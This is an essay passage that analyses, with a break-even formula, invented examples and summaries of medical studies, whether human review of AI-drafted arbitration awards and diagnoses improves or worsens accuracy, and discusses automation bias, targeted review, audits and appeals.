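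Paying compensation also doesn't give the association the right to decide. If someone takes your car without asking and then pays you its full value, they still had no right to take it. In arbitration, the parties can give the association that right by agreeing to unreviewed awards with guaranteed compensation, and two companies with a small dispute might sensibly do so. A tax office doesn't get the right this way, because taxpayers haven't agreed to such an arrangement.

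Liability works best where money makes up for nearly everything the person lost and mistakes are easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the fare difference he received was most of what he had asked for. A mother who wrongly loses custody of her child for two years can't get those years back, and she could receive a payment from the court's insurer without learning why she lost custody.

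## Whether human review makes decisions better

If an arbitration association hires people to check the awards its model drafts, the reviewers will miss some wrong awards and change some correct ones. Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more awards than they make wrong.

### Review as a filter

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 awards and gets 50 of them wrong (all figures here are invented). A reviewer who reads every draft catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but she also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct awards, which adds 28 or 29. That makes 48 or 49 wrong awards, almost as many as without review. If she caught only 30% of the errors and wrongly overturned just as many correct awards, 63 or 64 would be wrong, and the parties would do better on average if nobody reviewed the drafts.

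Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct drafts that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong awards is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds:

e × c = (1 − e) × f

Suppose a model gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a human reviewer wrongly changes 3% of its correct ones. The reviewer then adds errors to 2.85% of all decisions (0.95 × 0.03), so they must correct at least 57% of the model's errors (0.0285 / 0.05) to avoid making decisions less accurate overall.

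As the model improves, the reviewer must catch a larger share of its errors to do more good than harm. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer would need to catch only 27% of its errors. At 3%, she would need to catch 97%. At 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm, because she would fix 10 awards and spoil almost 30. A law that requires human review could therefore improve decisions at first and worsen them a few years later, even if the same reviewers worked just as hard.

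The calculation assumes that every award is either right or wrong, that a reviewer who spots an error replaces it with the right answer, and that she is equally good at every kind of case. But in a close dispute about whether the owner waived the clause on written orders, two good arbitrators might disagree without either being clearly wrong. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally bad, yet a doctor who catches a few missed cancers may be well worth having even if she orders some unnecessary scans. If each model error does ten times as much damage as each error the reviewer adds, the reviewer needs to catch only 5.7% of the model's errors to break even.

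### Doctors with a model, doctors without one, and the model alone

Most experiments that measure these rates come from medicine, where researchers can compare answers with an accepted diagnosis. Their results are only indirect evidence about arbitrators.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors were given up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have written worse prompts, since the researchers had carefully developed the one used to test GPT-4 alone, and eight of the doctors had never used the system. So the gap doesn't show that doctors saw good answers and rejected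 them.

The same pattern appeared in many other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The most important factor was which of them was stronger. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of the AI systems were older classifiers, which sort cases into categories and don't write explanations.

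In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. The second comparison is also slightly biased against people with AI, because the higher of two noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

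Better design can help doctors benefit from a model. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that analyzed each case itself, compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% with conventional references, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw it before answering. The model alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either score with the model. Using the model clearly improved the doctors' scores, but the trial found no sign that adding a doctor made the answers more accurate than the model's own.

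### A filter with real numbers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers needed to fill in the formula. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then after seeing a system's answers and cited sources. The system was built on the model Llama 4 Scout. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

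That is a large improvement on doctors working alone. The result looks different with the system's answer as the draft and the doctor as its reviewer. The table shows this comparison, calculated from the study's counts.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

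The system was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors corrected 34% of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. They finished with 128 wrong answers, whereas accepting every answer from the system would have left 92. They would have had to correct 73% of the system's errors to offset the ones they introduced.

The comparison probably favors the system, because the questions came from public benchmarks, which Llama 4 may have seen in training, and the doctors had no patient to examine. The researchers also didn't ask the doctors to approve or reject a draft. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that studies of this kind isolate complex reasoning and don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. But a reviewer who works only from a file, or an arbitrator who decides on documents alone, is in much the same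 position as these doctors.

### Google's test of medical oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the arbitrator's job. The system, g-AMIE, runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It interviews a patient by text without giving any medical advice, then drafts a clinical note with a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. An experienced doctor reads the draft alongside the transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The study used 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, a group of less experienced doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews and wrote the same kinds of notes. The supervising doctors didn't know who had produced each note.

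Independent doctors then rated the notes before and after editing. The edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 6.7% of the scenarios (about 4) and made it worse in 21.7% (about 13). When less experienced doctors had written the note, the edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of the scenarios. The supervisors could add more to weaker drafts, as the formula would predict.

Some of the declines may be less serious than they sound. Supervisors often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its justification for the list of possible diagnoses, and their edits affected the treatment plans less. The supervisors were also new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. The supervised system still produced better results than the supervised humans. But the raters judged the supervisor's decision right in only half of g-AMIE's cases,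 and their usual complaint was that the supervisor hadn't edited the note properly.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias would explain a low catch rate. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to people giving less of their limited attention to a task that a machine usually does well.

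*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

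Training doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

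The 14-point difference includes both the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice, because the other doctors had good advice on the same three cases and no group worked without the model. Dratsch's experiment has the same limitation. Also, no association would use a model that was wrong in half of its cases. When errors are rarer, reviewers have fewer chances to follow one, but they also have less reason to stay alert.

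Fluent explanations add to the problem, because a reviewer can mistake a well-written reason for a correct one. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had been right on their own kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the system's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought a source did. The samples are small, and sources may have looked supportive mainly on questions that were confusing anyway, but the difference is very large. A real clause cited next to a wrong conclusion could mislead an arbitrator in the same way.

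Explanations also have benefits. The dermatologists adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34% when none did. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, although they warn that this part of their analysis can't establish causes. Explanations seem to make people more willing to accept an answer, which helps when the answer is right. Without them, reviewers might catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct awards.

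### When people ignore good advice

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, about an experiment with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its findings too little weight. In the formula, such a reviewer has a high f, and warning her about automation bias could make her reject even more correct drafts.

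Some studies found little harm from following AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's prediction in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so the pathologists saw very little bad advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a model prepared reports for some specialists before the consultation. The researchers couldn't tell those specialists' notes from the notes of colleagues who received no report. This is good evidence against widespread copying, but it could also mean that the specialists barely used the reports.

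In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. These switches corrected 29 wrong answers and made 38 right answers wrong, so the benefit and harm nearly cancelled out. Time pressure didn't make experts switch from right to wrong answers more often, but it seemed to make those errors larger.

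### Time and lost skill

A review thorough enough to catch errors may save little time, and hospitals usually buy these systems because their doctors are short of time. Supervising g-AMIE took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent more than ten minutes on each case even with the model's help. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ analysis, adds that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. A doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is harmless despite the AI's warning has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and accept the risk of a lawsuit if the AI was right.

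Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors the longer they use a model. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only watch an automatic process lose the skills they would need to take over. They also need more skill than before, because they take over only when something unusual has gone wrong.

The best evidence of such a decline in medicine comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

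It is less clear whether language models have the same effect on reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use models to get answers may not learn to list possible diagnoses themselves, but it bases this mainly on opinion pieces and surveys. Arbitrators might be at particular risk, because they learn to judge close cases partly by writing awards. An arbitrator who has reviewed 500 drafts about change orders but written none may be no better at spotting a bad argument than when she started.

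### Rules that require a human in the loop

Many laws and guidelines nevertheless rely on human review. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they let governments adopt flawed algorithms with the assurance that a person will catch the mistakes. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the system goes into use.

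Medical writers have since reached similar conclusions. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review "symbolic reassurance" in a Lancet Viewpoint of June 2026, which *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarizes and quotes. Their reasons are that AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, that a single reviewer is unlikely to notice harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that clinicians don't have the time or freedom to question its output. They want to move liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and use the AI, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful systems.

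The filter calculation doesn't account for their point about groups. A reviewer who checks one award at a time can't tell that a model is too strict with contractors who write poor English.

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II also thinks that medical AI policy depends too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, says the assumption that human review is reliable doesn't always hold. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes a proposal that sets four conditions for effective review: the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able in practice to intervene.

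These conditions are sensible, but the experiments suggest they aren't sufficient. The doctors in Pakistan had training in AI and could ignore the model, and the dermatologists could change any answer. Green's demand for evidence seems better than a longer list of conditions, because an agency can meet every condition on paper without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

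Reviewers are often advised to record their own judgment before they see the model's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and other ways of making people think first reduced overreliance on the AI more than giving them explanations did, although people liked these designs less.

The medical trials give weaker support to the recommendation that people answer before seeing the system's answer. The dermatologists all answered first, but still abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a source seemed to support the system's wrong answer. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between doctors who answered first and doctors who saw the model's analysis first, but those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

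In that trial, the model was also supposed to analyze each case independently, but it unexpectedly failed to do so when doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. Its analysis included every one of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. An arbitrator who wants a second opinion should therefore give the model the file without her own conclusion.

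Judging first also keeps reviewers in practice and leaves a record of how often they were right on their own, whether or not it improves the immediate decision. Without that record, an association can't tell whether a reviewer agrees with the model because both are right or because she has stopped checking.

### Aiming review at doubtful cases

The same reviewer does more good if she sees drafts that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a warning system flags 200 of the 1,000 drafts, including 35 of the 50 that are wrong. The table shows the average number of wrong awards if reviewers still overturn 3% of the correct drafts they see.

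| | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 |
| Review of all 1,000 drafts | 48.5 | 63.5 |
| Review of the 200 flagged drafts | 34 | 44.5 |

Even the weaker reviewer now reduces the number of errors, while doing a fifth of the work. But flagged cases are probably harder, so she may do worse on them than is assumed in the table. Rajpurkar's experiment suggests one way around this. Radiologists did best with AI when they were uncertain and it was confident, and its uncertain recommendations made them perform worse. He proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. Under this approach, an arbitrator would decide the doubtful cases from the file, without a draft that might mislead her.

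The newest trial of warnings, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had encouraging results. In it, 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than a model's natural errors. If all the models learned the same misconception about waivers from similar text, the light would stay green despite the error.

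There is much more evidence for sorting cases by risk outside language models. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read each lower-risk scan, and two read each of the highest-risk scans. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In results from 2025, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading work by 44%. A person still looked at every scan. The radiologists could also see what the software had marked as suspicious, so the sorting alone may not explain the gain.

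### Auditing samples

An association can't use the formula without knowing e, c and f. To estimate them, it could have careful arbitrators decide a random sample of cases from the file alone, then compare their decisions with the model's drafts and with the awards that reviewers approved. It could also plant some wrong drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. It would have to withdraw the planted drafts before anyone issued them.

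Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose an audit that hospitals would run before adopting a model. Doctors and the model diagnose the same cases separately, and the hospital counts how often both are wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%. Doctors would therefore miss a fifth of the model's errors even if they ignored its answer completely, because they would get those cases wrong on their own.

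Nobody has tested whether such audits improve care, and they need a lot of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An association that handles 1,000 claims a year could estimate how often its model is wrong, but it couldn't measure shared errors well.

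Regular audits can also detect a faulty update. Such an update might suddenly raise the model's error rate from 5% to 20%, and then even the reviewer who catches 30% of errors would be worth having. People sometimes defend universal review for this reason. A monthly audit of a sample of cases could reveal the problem for much less money, though too late for the people whose cases the model had decided that month.

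### Appeal to a person

Appeals also direct review toward likely errors, because people who have wrongly lost have more reason to complain. If half of the parties with wrong awards and a tenth of those with correct ones ask for a human decision, the 1,000 awards in the example produce 120 appeals, 25 of them justified. A reviewer who corrects only 30% of the errors appealed and wrongly changes 3% of the correct awards appealed would reduce the number of wrong awards from 50 to about 45.

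Appeals of health insurance denials suggest that review can help people who appeal, but that most people don't. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the treatment requests that private Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI played a part.

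People can appeal only the mistakes they notice. The contractor knows he lost and can read why, but a patient whose doctor approves a wrong diagnosis may not find out for years. Appeals also favor people with time, money and confidence, so an association that relies on appeals would need to make them cheap and tell losing parties plainly how to file.

### Keeping a reviewer who lowers accuracy

Suppose an audit shows that reviewers catch 30% of errors but make 3% of correct awards wrong, so reviewing every draft adds about 14 wrong awards per 1,000. The association might keep the reviewers anyway, because the parties want a person who can answer for each award. But reviewers who miss most errors probably haven't worked through the files, in which case they can't explain the awards properly either. An organization could also use the reviewers' approval to argue that the GDPR's rules on solely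 automated decisions don't apply.

The choice is harder if the reviewers are good but the model is better. Say the model is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases, and careful reviewers correct 6 of those errors but change 30 correct awards to wrong ones. Review then raises the number of wrong awards from 10 to 34. In every case, someone has read the contract and can explain the result, but 24 more people have wrongly lost money or failed to collect it.

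Anyone who, like Raz, values authority for its results should give up universal review in this case. A person who thinks that people may bind one another only as equals could keep it and accept the extra errors, much as a democrat accepts some worse laws for the sake of elections. In arbitration, an association could publish the error rates with and without review and let the parties choose.

The association might also be able to keep the reviewer and limit the damage. Amoei and colleagues recommend that when the doctor and the model disagree, an independent second doctor should decide. Suppose a reviewer could overturn a draft only if a second arbitrator, who didn't know which side the model took, reached the same conclusion. If the two arbitrators' errors are independent, together they would catch 36% of the model's errors and spoil fewer than 0.1% of its correct awards. With a model that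 is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, about 7 awards would end up wrong, and the second arbitrator would read only about 36 files. Arbitrators with similar training would probably share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, and nobody has tested the arrangement on awards. A reviewer would also sometimes be outvoted and have to explain to the contractor an award that she thought was wrong.
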